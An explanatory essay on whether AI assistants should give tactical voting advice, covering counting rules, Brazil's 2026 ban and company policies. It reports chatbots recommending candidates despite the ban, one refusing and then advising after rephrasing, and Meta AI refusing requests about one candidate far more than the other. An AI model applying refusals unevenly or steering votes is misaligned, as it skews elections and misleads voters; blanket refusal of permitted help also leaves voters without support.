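# Should AI assistants advise strategic voting under ranked-choice and other electoral systems?

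## How votes are counted and what a strategic ballot is

Before the June 2026 Los Angeles primary, a voter named Mia Taylor photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, whom she should vote for. Claude declined at first. When she asked for strategic options, it named a mayoral candidate to back to stop another. The New York Times reported the exchange in an article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Who should I vote for?* (2026).

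Strategic voting, or tactical voting, means casting a ballot that departs from one's true preferences in order to get a result one likes better. A familiar example is a minor candidate's supporter voting for a major candidate to keep out someone worse. Parties, newspapers and campaign groups have long given such advice in public. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini can now give it in private to anyone who asks. People disagree about whether they should, partly over values and partly over how elections work, which depends first on the rule for counting votes.

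### How many voters ask, and what they ask for

So far, only a minority of voters consult AI assistants about elections. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,273 US adults between 12 and 18 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections, although about half of American adults use chatbots for something.

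*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of these users had looked for candidates' positions and 71% had checked claims they had seen elsewhere. Forty per cent had wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for, and the same share had asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. Forty per cent of this group is roughly 3% of all adults, but that is a loose estimate because the group included only 427 respondents and its margin of error is nearly six points either way. Adults under 50 were almost three times as likely as older adults to use chatbots for election information (11% against 4%).

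British figures for using AI to help decide how to vote are somewhat higher. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the week before the May 2026 Scottish Parliament election, in which 7% of respondents, and 13% of those aged 16 to 24, had used a chatbot to help them decide whom to vote for. Sayeh Yousefi, Ben Tappin and Jens Koed Madsen surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults for the article on which LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) is based. According to Spill's copy of the LSE piece, 4.5% had used AI to help them decide and 14.1% were open to doing so in future.

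Estimates of how many voters use chatbots depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey around the 2024 general election, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots to seek information relevant to their choice (*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*). That is well above the 4.5% found two years later, presumably because looking up information is a much broader activity than asking for help with the decision.

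De León, Votta and colleagues (2025) report in *Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?* that, before the October 2025 parliamentary election, one in ten of 1,220 Dutch citizens thought they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. Among those aged 18 to 34, the figure was 17.2%. They suspect that the true number is higher, because people tend to under-report behaviour they think others disapprove of. American data give some reason to suspect that it is lower. In May 2026 Change Research found that 15% of voters expected to turn to chatbots for political information (caucusai, 2026, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*), but in October Pew found that only 8% of adults were doing so. The two American samples differ too much for a strict comparison.

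Requests also vary. Some people want facts about voting, such as how to register, where to vote and who is standing. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tests two AI products on questions of this sort. Anyone can check the replies against official records.

Other people want an assistant to match their views to candidates. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). He said he usually votes for Republicans but turns to Democrats or a third party when the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates were closest to his values. Voting advice applications, such as the Dutch StemWijzer,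 did this job long before chatbots. They are questionnaires built to match a voter's opinions to parties or candidates by a published method.

Some voters ask an AI assistant for tactical advice after it has matched them with candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Robert Siebelink, a Californian Democrat facing 61 candidates for governor, used Claude to find the ones who shared his values, narrowed the list to Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer, and then asked how to choose strategically between them. He chose Becerra. A good answer to such a question needs the voter's order of preference, the counting rule, and a forecast of how everyone else will vote. No official record contains that forecast. None of the survey figures separates out tactical requests, so their number is unknown.

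### Four counting rules

Under **plurality**, each voter chooses one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Members of the British House of Commons and most members of the US Congress win their seats this way. In a race with three serious candidates, one can win even if nearly two thirds of voters oppose them.

A **top-two primary** puts all candidates, whatever their party, in one first round. The two with the most votes advance to a second election, even if both belong to the same party. California elects its governor this way. Los Angeles elects its mayor similarly, except that a candidate who gets a majority in the first round wins without a second. A party that fields many candidates risks splitting its vote so thinly that none of them advances.

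In **ranked-choice voting** (here, the single-winner version, also called instant-runoff voting), voters rank the candidates in order of preference. Officials first count each ballot for its top-ranked candidate. If nobody has a majority, they eliminate the last-place candidate and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the next candidate on it who is still in the race. They repeat this until someone has a majority of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate. Maine uses this method for congressional elections, and New York City uses it in primaries for mayor and other city offices.

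**Proportional representation with a threshold** fills a whole parliament by giving parties seats in proportion to their votes, but a party below a fixed share of the vote gets none. In Germany that share is 5%, with some exceptions. In the Netherlands it is about 0.67%, enough votes for one of the 150 seats in the lower house. Scotland mixes two of these systems. Each voter casts one vote for a constituency member under plurality and another for a regional party list, so a Scottish voter who asks a chatbot for tactical help may need different advice for each vote.

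### Sincere ballots and strategic ones

A sincere ballot ranks the candidates in the voter's true order of preference or, where the rule allows only one name, names the voter's favourite. A strategic ballot departs from that order to try to get a better result, and it is still strategic if it backfires. Neither term is a judgement of the voter's moral honesty. A strategic voter deceives nobody, because a ballot is an instruction to the people counting the votes, not testimony.

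The most common kind of strategic ballot is the compromise vote, in which a voter supports a more electable candidate over their favourite to keep out someone worse. Under plurality, this means giving up the vote for the favourite altogether. On a ranked ballot, the voter can still put the favourite second, but this may help the favourite less than it seems to, because the favourite can be eliminated before that second choice is counted.

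In a push-over vote, a voter helps a weak opponent advance so that the voter's favourite faces that opponent, rather than a stronger one, in the last round. This can only work under a rule with multiple rounds, so it is possible in top-two primaries and ranked-choice voting but not in a plurality election.

Thresholds create other reasons to vote strategically. Suppose that 1,000 people vote, that the threshold is 5%, and that party A has 460 votes, its small ally B has 45 and their common opponent C has 495. B wins no seats, so C has 495 of the 955 votes that count and wins a majority of the seats. If five of A's supporters lend their votes to B, B reaches 50 votes and enters parliament, and the two allies have 505 votes between them to C's 495. B's supporters could produce the same total by all voting for A, which would be ordinary compromise voting.

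Truncation means ranking fewer candidates than the rules allow. A voter may do this because the remaining names are unfamiliar, or because they believe a second choice will count against their first. A ballot is exhausted, and drops out of the count, when every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated. This can happen because the voter truncated the ballot or because the rules limit the number of rankings. New York City, for example, allows five, however many candidates are running.

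Every reasonable counting rule for three or more candidates is manipulable, meaning that some voter or group could at times gain by voting strategically, so changing the rule would not eliminate strategic voting. Rules differ in which voters have a reason to do it, as a small example electorate can show.

### One hundred voters and three candidates

Let the candidates be L, M and R, with M in the middle, and let the voters hold these preferences:

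- 40 rank L first, then M, then R
- 35 rank R first, then M, then L
- 13 rank M first, then L, then R
- 12 rank M first, then R, then L

Suppose everyone votes sincerely under ranked-choice voting. L has 40 first-choice votes, R has 35 and M has 25. M is eliminated, 13 of M's ballots go to L and 12 to R, and L wins by 53 to 47.

The 35 supporters of R now have their worst result. If six of them had ranked M first and R second, L would still have had 40 first places, but M would have had 31 and R 29. R would then have been eliminated, all 29 of its ballots would have passed to M, and M would have won by 60 to 40. The six would have gained by ranking their favourite second, because they prefer M to L. If only five had done so, M and R would have tied at 30, and a tie-break would have decided which was eliminated.

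| Candidate | Sincere ballots, first count | Sincere ballots, final count | Six R voters put M first, first count | Six R voters put M first, final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 40 | 53 | 40 | 40 |
| M | 25 | out | 31 | 60 |
| R | 35 | 47 | 29 | out |

M could win because M is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat each rival head-to-head. M would beat L 60 to 40 and R 65 to 35. On sincere ballots, though, M never faces either rival alone, because M has too few first-place votes to survive the first count.

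On sincere ballots, L also wins under plurality, with 40 votes, but more voters have a reason to vote strategically. If the 12 voters who like M best and R second switched to R, R would win by 47 to 40. Alternatively, 16 of R's supporters could switch to M, who would win with 41 votes. If neither group switches, L wins. Under ranked-choice voting, M's supporters don't need to switch, because their ballots transfer to their next choices once M is eliminated. R's supporters still have a reason to, because R reaches the final count but loses, and their second choices don't count while R is still in the race. The common claim that voters under ranked-choice voting can safely put their favourite first is therefore true for M's supporters in this election but not for R's.

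In a top-two primary, L and R would advance to the second round, and L would win it 53 to 47 if the same people voted and nobody changed their mind. With three candidates, the two rules work the same way, and the compromise by six of R's supporters works under both.

Push-over votes work differently under the two systems. Suppose L's supporters learn of the compromise. L would beat R in a final but lose to M, so they want R back in second place. Three of them vote for R in the first round of the primary, which makes the count L 37, R 32 and M 31. L and R advance, the three switch back to L in the second round, and L wins 53 to 47. Under ranked-choice voting the first count is the same, but the three cannot switch back. Their ballots stay with R, their first choice, because R is still in the race, and the final count is a 50–50 tie. A fourth push-over vote would make R win 51 to 49, the worst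 result for every one of L's supporters. A push-over vote can work under ranked-choice voting, but only if the favourite would still beat the weak opponent after losing those votes to them.

Truncation can hurt voters even when they don't intend it as a strategy. If seven of the 13 voters who rank M, L, R in the sincere-ballot example leave everything after M blank, their ballots are exhausted when M is eliminated. L then rises to 46 votes and R to 47, so R wins with a majority of the 93 ballots still counting, though R was the last choice of all seven. They gained nothing by leaving the rankings blank, because under this rule a lower ranking counts only after every candidate above it has been eliminated. Ranking a second choice therefore cannot harm the first. With four or more candidates, it may occasionally harm the third choice, by keeping the second in the race and causing the third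 to be eliminated when only the third could have beaten someone worse.

All of these moves depend on knowing how many voters hold each preference. R's six compromisers were right because only 12 of M's 25 supporters preferred R to L. If 16 had, a difference of four voters in a hundred, R would have beaten L by 51 to 49 on sincere ballots, and the same six votes would have elected M instead of R, the compromisers' favourite.

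### Useful advice that keeps the ballot sincere

The seven voters who left their ballots incomplete needed only to be told to rank L second if they preferred L to R. They could have followed that advice without voting tactically or misstating a preference, and in this electorate, whether they followed it would determine the winner.

A limit on the number of rankings makes the same kind of advice harder to give. Suppose a voter in a New York City primary with eleven candidates has five favourites, all long shots. A ballot ranking those five is sincere, but it will probably be exhausted before the final count. If the voter keeps the first four and gives fifth place to the more acceptable of the two likely finalists, the ballot stays in the count to the end, and the names on it are still in the voter's true order. This ballot omits the fifth favourite, who then counts as if ranked below the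 finalist, but no ballot with five places can report a voter's full order of eleven candidates.

To give that advice, an assistant has to judge who the finalists will be, as it does when asked to suggest a compromise vote. Advice to fill in every available ranking requires only knowledge of the voting rule and the voter's preferences. An assistant that refused to suggest insincere ballots but gave all other voting advice would still have to forecast elections.

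## The view that assistants should give no voting advice

Some people think Claude should have kept to its first answer to Mia Taylor. They say an assistant may tell voters where to vote and how the count works, but should not rank candidates, match a voter to a candidate or suggest a tactical ballot. Brazil wrote roughly this position into law in March 2026. Critics in Europe mostly want a looser rule that lets companies offer personal advice once they meet high standards.

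### The accountability argument

During Hungary's 2026 parliamentary campaign, the rights group Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of opinions that exactly matched the positions of each of five parties and asked which party to vote for. Both often picked the wrong one. In *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, written for Liberties, Simon raises three other objections. The makers of voting advice applications follow a clear method, whereas general chatbots "do not disclose a clear methodology for political matching". Repeating the same question sometimes produced a very different answer. No public body has the specific job of checking what chatbots tell voters about elections.

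Together, these complaints amount to an argument about accountability. Anyone can read a newspaper's endorsement and attack its reasoning, but a chatbot's advice reaches one person in private, and the next person with the same views may get different advice. Warnings don't seem to help much. Answers from both systems often began with a disclaimer that they could not tell users how to vote, then ranked the parties anyway, and Simon suspects that the disclaimer made the advice look more trustworthy.

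Another worry is who owns the assistants. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, opposes a ban but grants that the US government could interfere in foreign elections through orders or laws aimed at American chatbot companies. Erikson writes that most countries "lack sovereignty over a growing source of political information and guidance". Advertising could also distort advice, since OpenAI has been testing ads in ChatGPT and campaigns might one day pay to appear in its answers.

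Another argument for this view is scale. If 1,000 voters each consult a different friend and 100 get bad advice, their mistakes will probably scatter among the candidates and partly cancel out. But if all 1,000 consult one model with a consistent lean, the 100 misdirected votes may all go the same way. Dutch tests found such a lean, with chatbots recommending two of 15 parties far too often. Theo Araujo, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, told the news agency AFP that people probably assume chatbots are neutral and so read their answers less critically.

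Most of this argument concerns matching voters to candidates, and it applies unevenly to tactical advice. A voter who already has an order of preference doesn't need a hidden matching method. The assistant can name the poll it relies on, state the counting rule and show how its advice follows from them, and the voter can check each step. Opacity is therefore a weaker objection to tactical advice, but shared error is a stronger one, because many of a candidate's supporters could switch at once if the assistant wrongly forecast that the candidate couldn't win.

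### Brazil's rule of March 2026

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) both organises elections and judges disputes about them. On 2 March 2026 its seven judges unanimously amended the rules on campaign advertising. The new paragraph on AI, in TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), binds internet companies that offer AI systems but places no duty on the voter who asks.

The companies may not "ranquear, recomendar, sugerir ou priorizar" (rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise) candidates, campaigns, parties or party alliances. Their systems also may not give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone "de maneira direta ou indireta" (directly or indirectly). These bans apply "ainda que solicitado" (even if the user requests it).

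Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted the resolution, said the ban on recommendations was meant to prevent algorithmic interference in how people decide their vote. Because the court wanted to protect the decision itself, the ban applies even when a voter asks for a recommendation.

The paragraph sets no penalty, and the resolution's daily fine applies only to breaches of a different article. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could still order a daily fine for chatbot advice, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). No rule fixes the amount in advance, and a company could challenge it. Another lawyer, Fernando Neisser, says in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* that the court can spell out how election law applies but cannot use a resolution to create a new penalty or offence.

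In late July the court ordered large internet companies, generally those with more than five million monthly users in Brazil, to file compliance plans by 16 August (TSE, 2026). Chatbot providers had to describe the technical safeguards that stop their systems from favouring candidates or recommending a vote, and say how often they test them. If a company filed nothing, the court could publicly list it, demand the information directly, and bar it from the registration that goes with selling paid political promotion. Losing that registration would hurt a social network that sells political advertising but have little effect on a chatbot company that sells none.

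### Would the wording cover a "voto útil"?

If no candidate wins a majority in the first round of Brazil's presidential election, the top two go on to a second. Brazilians call a compromise vote in the first round a *voto útil*, or useful vote. Whether an assistant may advise on one seems to depend on how specific the answer is.

An assistant could explain in general terms how a compromise vote works without naming, ranking or recommending any candidate. A court would have to interpret indirect favouring very broadly to forbid this, although one could argue that such an explanation always helps the front-runners.

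Suppose instead that a voter tells the assistant they prefer A to B and B to C, and it replies that voting for B is the best way to stop C. The assistant has expressed no preference of its own, but the ban still appears to cover its answer, because the text lists recommending a vote separately from giving an opinion, and the user's request doesn't exempt the answer. Advising only on how to stop C, without naming B, would probably also break the ban, since the text forbids disfavouring a candidate.

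A voter who asks only which candidates have a realistic chance is a harder case. The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) has tested chatbots against the rule, and its *Boca de IA* (2026) treats any ordering of candidates as a forbidden ranking, whatever the criterion. ITS Rio adopted this reading because there was no settled case law. When Perplexity, an AI search tool, cited polls and a betting market and called Tarcísio de Freitas "o nome mais forte" (the strongest name) for governor of São Paulo, ITS Rio classed the phrase as an implicit recommendation. If the courts agreed, an assistant could not give the forecast that a tactical vote depends on, although a newspaper could print the same poll. A narrower reading would let the assistant report the poll and leave the voter to draw the conclusion.

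### Chatbots went on answering

A few weeks after the rule took effect, AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini about the best candidates for 2026, and all three ranked politicians. ChatGPT listed Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema as the "technically" best options, even though Freitas had ruled out running for president. OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates. Google said that Gemini's answers respond to users' prompts and do not necessarily reflect the company's views.

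ITS Rio put about a dozen questions to each of seven chatbots in March, before the rule, and again in May. The questions included "Who should I vote for?" and "Who is the best candidate?" for president and for governor in five states. The average share of answers containing a ranking rose from 66% to 78%.

| Chatbot | Answers with a ranking, March | Answers with a ranking, May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
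| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

The increase does not show that the rule backfired. Meta AI accounts for all of it, and ITS Rio notes that Meta had replaced the model behind it in April. The average for the other six chatbots fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. With so few questions, one answer moves a chatbot's score by eight or nine points. ITS Rio's definition is also broad enough to include a list of candidates in order of their poll results. Some answers went further. For example, when asked about crime, Grok offered a "practical recommendation" that singled out Ronaldo Caiado's record.

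*Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) describes a test that Eko, a campaign group, ran between 24 June and 1 July. Eko's researchers invented a right-wing voter, a progressive voter and a neutral one, and put the same 25 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI. Some answers suggested candidates, and some changed with the voter's politics. Meta AI gave wholly or partly wrong answers 24% of the time, ChatGPT and Grok 12% each, and Gemini 8%.

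Answers that change with the voter's politics are not necessarily a sign of bias, since voting advice applications also give different users different results. The Brazilian rule forbids recommendations whether or not they are biased, while Liberties would object that nobody can check how the chatbot got from the voter's profile to the name it recommended.

All these tests took place before the August deadline for compliance plans. They show that the rule alone did not stop the chatbots, but they can't show how the chatbots behaved in the last weeks of the campaign.

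### What the court had enforced by the election

*Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reports that eleven platforms filed plans with Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, and that the plans mentioned ways to avoid recommending a vote. By early September, prosecutors were investigating the conduct of large technology companies and had asked the court about its meetings with AI platforms, according to *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026). Five days before the first round on 4 October, *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026) still described novel interpretations of the AI rules and difficulties in applying them.

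After the election, the court fined one company in a case involving an assistant, though not for voting advice. Richter (2026) reports in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* that the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais on 10 November. The coalition behind President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had accused Meta of limiting the reach of his content and favouring his rival, Flávio Bolsonaro. During the campaign, the court gave Meta seventeen orders, including one to make Meta AI treat requests about the two candidates alike. Figueiredo (2026), in *Meta AI apresenta resultados diferentes em pedidos com Lula e Flávio*, had found that the assistant blocked requests for images of Lula but produced artwork of Bolsonaro.

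According to Meta's own figures, cited in the TSE's judgment *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the tool refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of those about the other before Meta corrected it. The court fined Meta for obeying orders late and incompletely and for providing vague information. It did not find that Meta had meant to help either side.

The case is still relevant to voting advice because it shows how unevenly an assistant can apply a refusal policy. Meta AI let through about 75% of requests about one candidate and about 2% of requests about the other. An assistant that refused tactical questions this unevenly would favour one side even if it never recommended a candidate.

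Companies must report by 19 December 2026 on how they carried out their plans. The July order keeps the specific results of their safeguard tests confidential, which is awkward in a system that responds to a lack of public oversight.

### Conditional refusal in Europe

The Dutch data protection authority warned voters before the October 2025 election not to use chatbots for voting advice. Erikson reports that the authority tested chatbots again before the March 2026 municipal elections and found that they recommended local parties much less often than national ones, apparently because they had less information about the local parties.

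Liberties says AI companies should give no personalised voting advice unless they meet "high standards of accuracy, transparency, consistency, and accountability". Until then, their assistants should send voters to official election sites or trusted voting advice applications. These would not help much with a tactical question, since neither usually forecasts the result. Liberties also criticises ChatGPT and Gemini for including almost nothing about strategic voting, electoral thresholds or possible coalitions. That criticism makes more sense as a call for better advice than as an argument for never giving any.

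EU law does not ban AI voting advice. The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence an election's outcome or how people vote. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, and ensure accuracy and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

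The word "intended" matters more for chatbots than the date. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the one its provider gives it. A company that sold a voting assistant would find it hard to deny such a purpose, but the maker of a general chatbot could say that it built the product for other things and that users brought up elections themselves.

Other duties may apply to general chatbots. As Simon explains, the Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce foreseeable risks to democratic processes. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections. Chatbots fit that law poorly because they do some of a search engine's work but write personal answers instead of returning links. Liberties wants regulators to close this gap with safeguards for any AI system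 that can influence how people vote.

### Less informed voters and the case for audits

Erikson thinks Brazil was right to act but went too far. Party platforms and detailed news coverage are most useful to people who already know something about politics, and even voting advice applications mainly attract educated and politically interested users. A chatbot will answer basic questions at any hour, at the user's level and without judging them. A ban would take this help from the people with the fewest alternatives, including many younger adults, who use chatbots more than older adults do.

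Supporters of a ban can answer that these voters are also the least likely to notice a mistake. Someone who already follows politics would have known that Freitas was not running for president. Nobody has yet measured whether the information helps less informed voters more than the errors harm them.

Erikson wants governments to require companies to write policies on voting advice and to have independent auditors assess both the policies and the quality of the advice. A politically independent agency could oversee this. In countries that lack one, such as Canada, universities or civil society groups could do the audits for now, if given funding and access to data. Few voters would read the results, but journalists would report them, as they did the Dutch authority's findings, and the coverage would give companies a reason to improve.

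This proposal addresses much of the accountability argument. Auditors can repeat a question a thousand times, measure how much the answers vary and look for a consistent lean. They can do less about ownership, since a government could pressure a company the day after an audit. Audits can also be combined with a ban. Under the Brazilian court's July order, the court can demand a technical audit, and a company's own word does not count as proof of compliance.

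### Refusal also affects elections

A refusal can change who wins. If the six compromisers in the earlier example of one hundred voters had asked an assistant for help, been refused and voted sincerely, their last choice would have won. Other voters may get tactical advice from a party, a newspaper or a well-informed friend, so refusal gives an advantage to people who already have good advisers.

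Defenders of refusal can reply that a company is more responsible for votes it recommends than for votes on which it gives no advice, and that parties can still advise their supporters in public, where opponents can respond. This is somewhat persuasive if the assistant refuses everyone alike. Even then, refusal mainly disadvantages voters who would gain from a tactical vote and have nobody else to ask.

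### Bans are hard to enforce

João Victor Archegas, a lawyer at ITS Rio, told Courthouse News that it is very hard to make foreign platforms follow Brazilian rules, and that companies would struggle to build a separate version of a model just for an election. Michelotti and Dourado (2026) add in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election* that the resolution leaves out what Brazilians call "mini-techs", small AI companies with no local office and hard-to-trace origins.

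Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, is more optimistic. She points out that Brazil's electoral courts have suspended accounts and whole platforms, and can act against parties and candidates when the account is abroad. Neisser says the courts can get content removed within an hour or two, partly because they have had working agreements with social networks since 2018. The courts had no such agreement with OpenAI when the rule came in.

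These powers suit public posts better than private advice. When a chatbot answers one voter, there is no public page for a judge to order taken down, and there may be no responsible candidate to punish. The court would have to rely on tests, user complaints and the companies' records. If the large companies complied and the small ones did not, voters who still wanted a recommendation could get one from the providers least likely to have checked it.

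## The view that assistants should explain tactics but not recommend a vote

OpenAI and Anthropic want their assistants to discuss politics freely and leave the decision to the voter. For tactical voting, that suggests a position between Brazil's ban and open recommendation. The assistant would explain how a tactical vote works and when it helps the voter, but would not tell anyone to cast one.

### What the companies have published

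The most detailed document is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It forbids the assistant to steer users towards any agenda of its own, and it counts refusing to engage with a controversial topic as a form of steering. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. OpenAI wants the assistant to offer relevant information and general arguments for Candidate Y. Both a flat refusal and an attack on X tailored to the man's concerns would break the rules.

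OpenAI's guidance on medical, legal and financial questions in its Model Spec is closer to the middle course. If a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, OpenAI says the assistant should decline to give direct advice but help the user think the decision through. OpenAI does not list voting among these subjects, and none of the changes that its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists for the 18 August 2026 revision concerns elections. In March 2026 OpenAI described the Model Spec as partly a target, and said it was not claiming that its models already follow it perfectly.

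OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026, updated 20 October) says ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control, and should not hide relevant facts to nudge anyone. The company also bans using its products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits anyone from running a public campaign chatbot on its models, but allows campaigns to use them to summarise polls and prepare internal plans. The ban does not cover a voter asking about their own ballot.

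In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its model, Claude. By default, Claude should be even-handed and avoid "unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. This does not settle what Claude should do when a voter asks for an opinion. The company also warns Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (24 April 2026) says answers should help people reach their own conclusions. When users ask about registration or polling places, Claude's website shows a banner pointing them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information.

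Google has concentrated on official facts. In December 2023 it announced limits on Gemini's answers to election questions, and in 2024 it extended them to other products, including the AI summaries in its search results. States United found that from about 2 February 2026, Google's AI replaced written answers with lists of links, especially for election questions. In *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, Google promises to provide voting requirements, key dates and results in Search and the Gemini app, with links to official sources. Democracy Works, the group behind TurboVote, supplies some of this information. Its *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (9 September 2026) said the group's data would appear in Google's AI search answers and soon in Gemini.

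Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* calls the OpenAI and Anthropic election statements notable for their similarities. Another similarity is that neither mentions tactical voting or ranked ballots, and the passages on politics in the Model Spec and Claude's constitution don't either. Both companies worry mainly about an assistant changing what people think of the candidates. Tactical advice need not do that, since a supporter of R who ranks M first on an assistant's advice still likes R best.

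### Four levels of help

An assistant can give more or less tactical help. The table shows what it might tell a supporter of R in the earlier 100-voter election, where L beats R in the final count but M would beat either of them head-to-head.

| Level of help | Example |
|---|---|
| How the count works | Officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those ballots to their next choices. |
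| What the ballot allows | You may rank one, two or all three candidates, in any order. |
| A conditional | If you prefer M to L and R cannot win, ranking M first can help. |
| A named recommendation | Rank M first. |

On this view, an assistant may do anything short of recommending a particular vote. The main argument is that a tactical vote involves a trade-off only the voter can judge. For example, a supporter of R can give up a first-place vote for R to improve the chance of stopping L. Some of R's supporters will think that obviously worthwhile, while others will want R's first-count total to be as high as possible, perhaps because donors and other parties will treat it as a measure of support. Explaining the trade-off is useful to both groups.

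Supporters of any candidate can also use the same explanation. A supporter of L, for example, could use it in an election where L was behind. But a recommendation to vote for a particular candidate always helps that candidate.

Explaining tactics without recommending a vote also gives ordinary voters some of what campaign professionals know. OpenAI lets campaigns use ChatGPT to summarise polls and plan, and Google's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* offers campaigns guidance on using AI responsibly. It would be odd for an assistant to explain what the polls imply to a candidate's staff but not to the candidate's supporters.

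However, explaining tactics without recommending a vote may be less useful to less informed voters. Someone who has never heard of a compromise vote may not work out what a conditional statement means for their own ballot, in which case this approach mainly helps people who needed little help.

Researchers at the University of Chicago may soon have indirect evidence on this. Their chatbot, CivicChats, explains ballot measures and can argue against the user's position or ask what values lie behind it, but it does not endorse a side. "Endorsements replace deliberation rather than facilitate it," said Mourad Heddaya, a member of the team, in the University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*. The team is now testing whether people who use it understand the measures better than those who don't use a chatbot. The results will be only loosely relevant to tactical voting,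 because most ballot measures offer only yes or no, and a voter with two options has no reason to vote against the one they prefer.

### When a conditional becomes a recommendation

Suppose a voter tells the assistant that she prefers R to M and M to L. The assistant gives her the conditional from the table, then finds a poll that matches the earlier example, in which R loses the final count to L.

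She has said that she prefers M to L, and the assistant has told her that R will lose. Both parts of the condition now hold, so ranking M first can help. The assistant has told her which candidate to move and where, even if it never writes "Rank M first".

Saying that a tactic can help is still slightly different from recommending it. The poll could be wrong, and the tactic works only if M can beat L and enough of R's other supporters make the same move. An assistant can explain all of this, but it can't know how much a first-place vote for R is worth to the voter. That is a good reason to leave the decision to her, though it hardly makes the answer neutral between M and L.

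The assistant could avoid implying a recommendation by leaving out the poll, but the voter would then have to find one herself before she could apply the correct rule it gave her. If she asked about R's chances, leaving out the poll would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Model Spec, which treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a form of lying.

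### Refusing first and advising later

Assistants have often refused a voting question and then answered a slightly different one. Mia Taylor wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican running for mayor. After Claude refused her first question, she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups as well as strategic options. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Claude then linked to voter guides, described each race and advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Pratt did not reach the second round, which was between Bass and Raman.

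Before Georgia's May primary, Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian. It did not answer directly at first, but when he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, it suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. The day before the November midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still recommending candidates.

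The change of answer is partly defensible. Taylor's first question came with only a photograph of her ballot, so any name would have reflected Claude's preferences or a guess about hers. Her second included something about her politics and what she wanted. But an assistant that needs this information can ask for it. If it declines instead, only people who know to rephrase the question get advice. Claude also went beyond the middle course when it named Bass.

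### Disclaimers and stated premises

Simon suspected that a disclaimer made the advice in the Hungarian answers look more trustworthy. Calling an assistant's advice "only an explanation" could have the same effect.

Defenders of the middle course can reply that conditional advice is more useful to voters than a general warning that the assistant may be wrong, because it identifies which facts would make the advice wrong, and voters can check those facts.

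In Taylor's race, if Bass was sure to advance and Raman was competing with Pratt for the other place, a vote for Raman would have done more to keep Pratt out. If Bass was the one at risk, a vote for Bass would have done more. A voter who hears only "vote for Bass" can't tell which situation the advice is based on, or notice when a new poll shows that it has changed.

Many voters will not check what an assistant tells them. Johnson told the newspaper he was not sure everything ChatGPT had told him was correct. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore Democrat, opened some of Claude's links before he filled in his ballot, but he spent an hour on a task that had taken him about 20 hours the previous time. An assistant that states its premises would still help a friend, journalist or auditor who reads the answer later.

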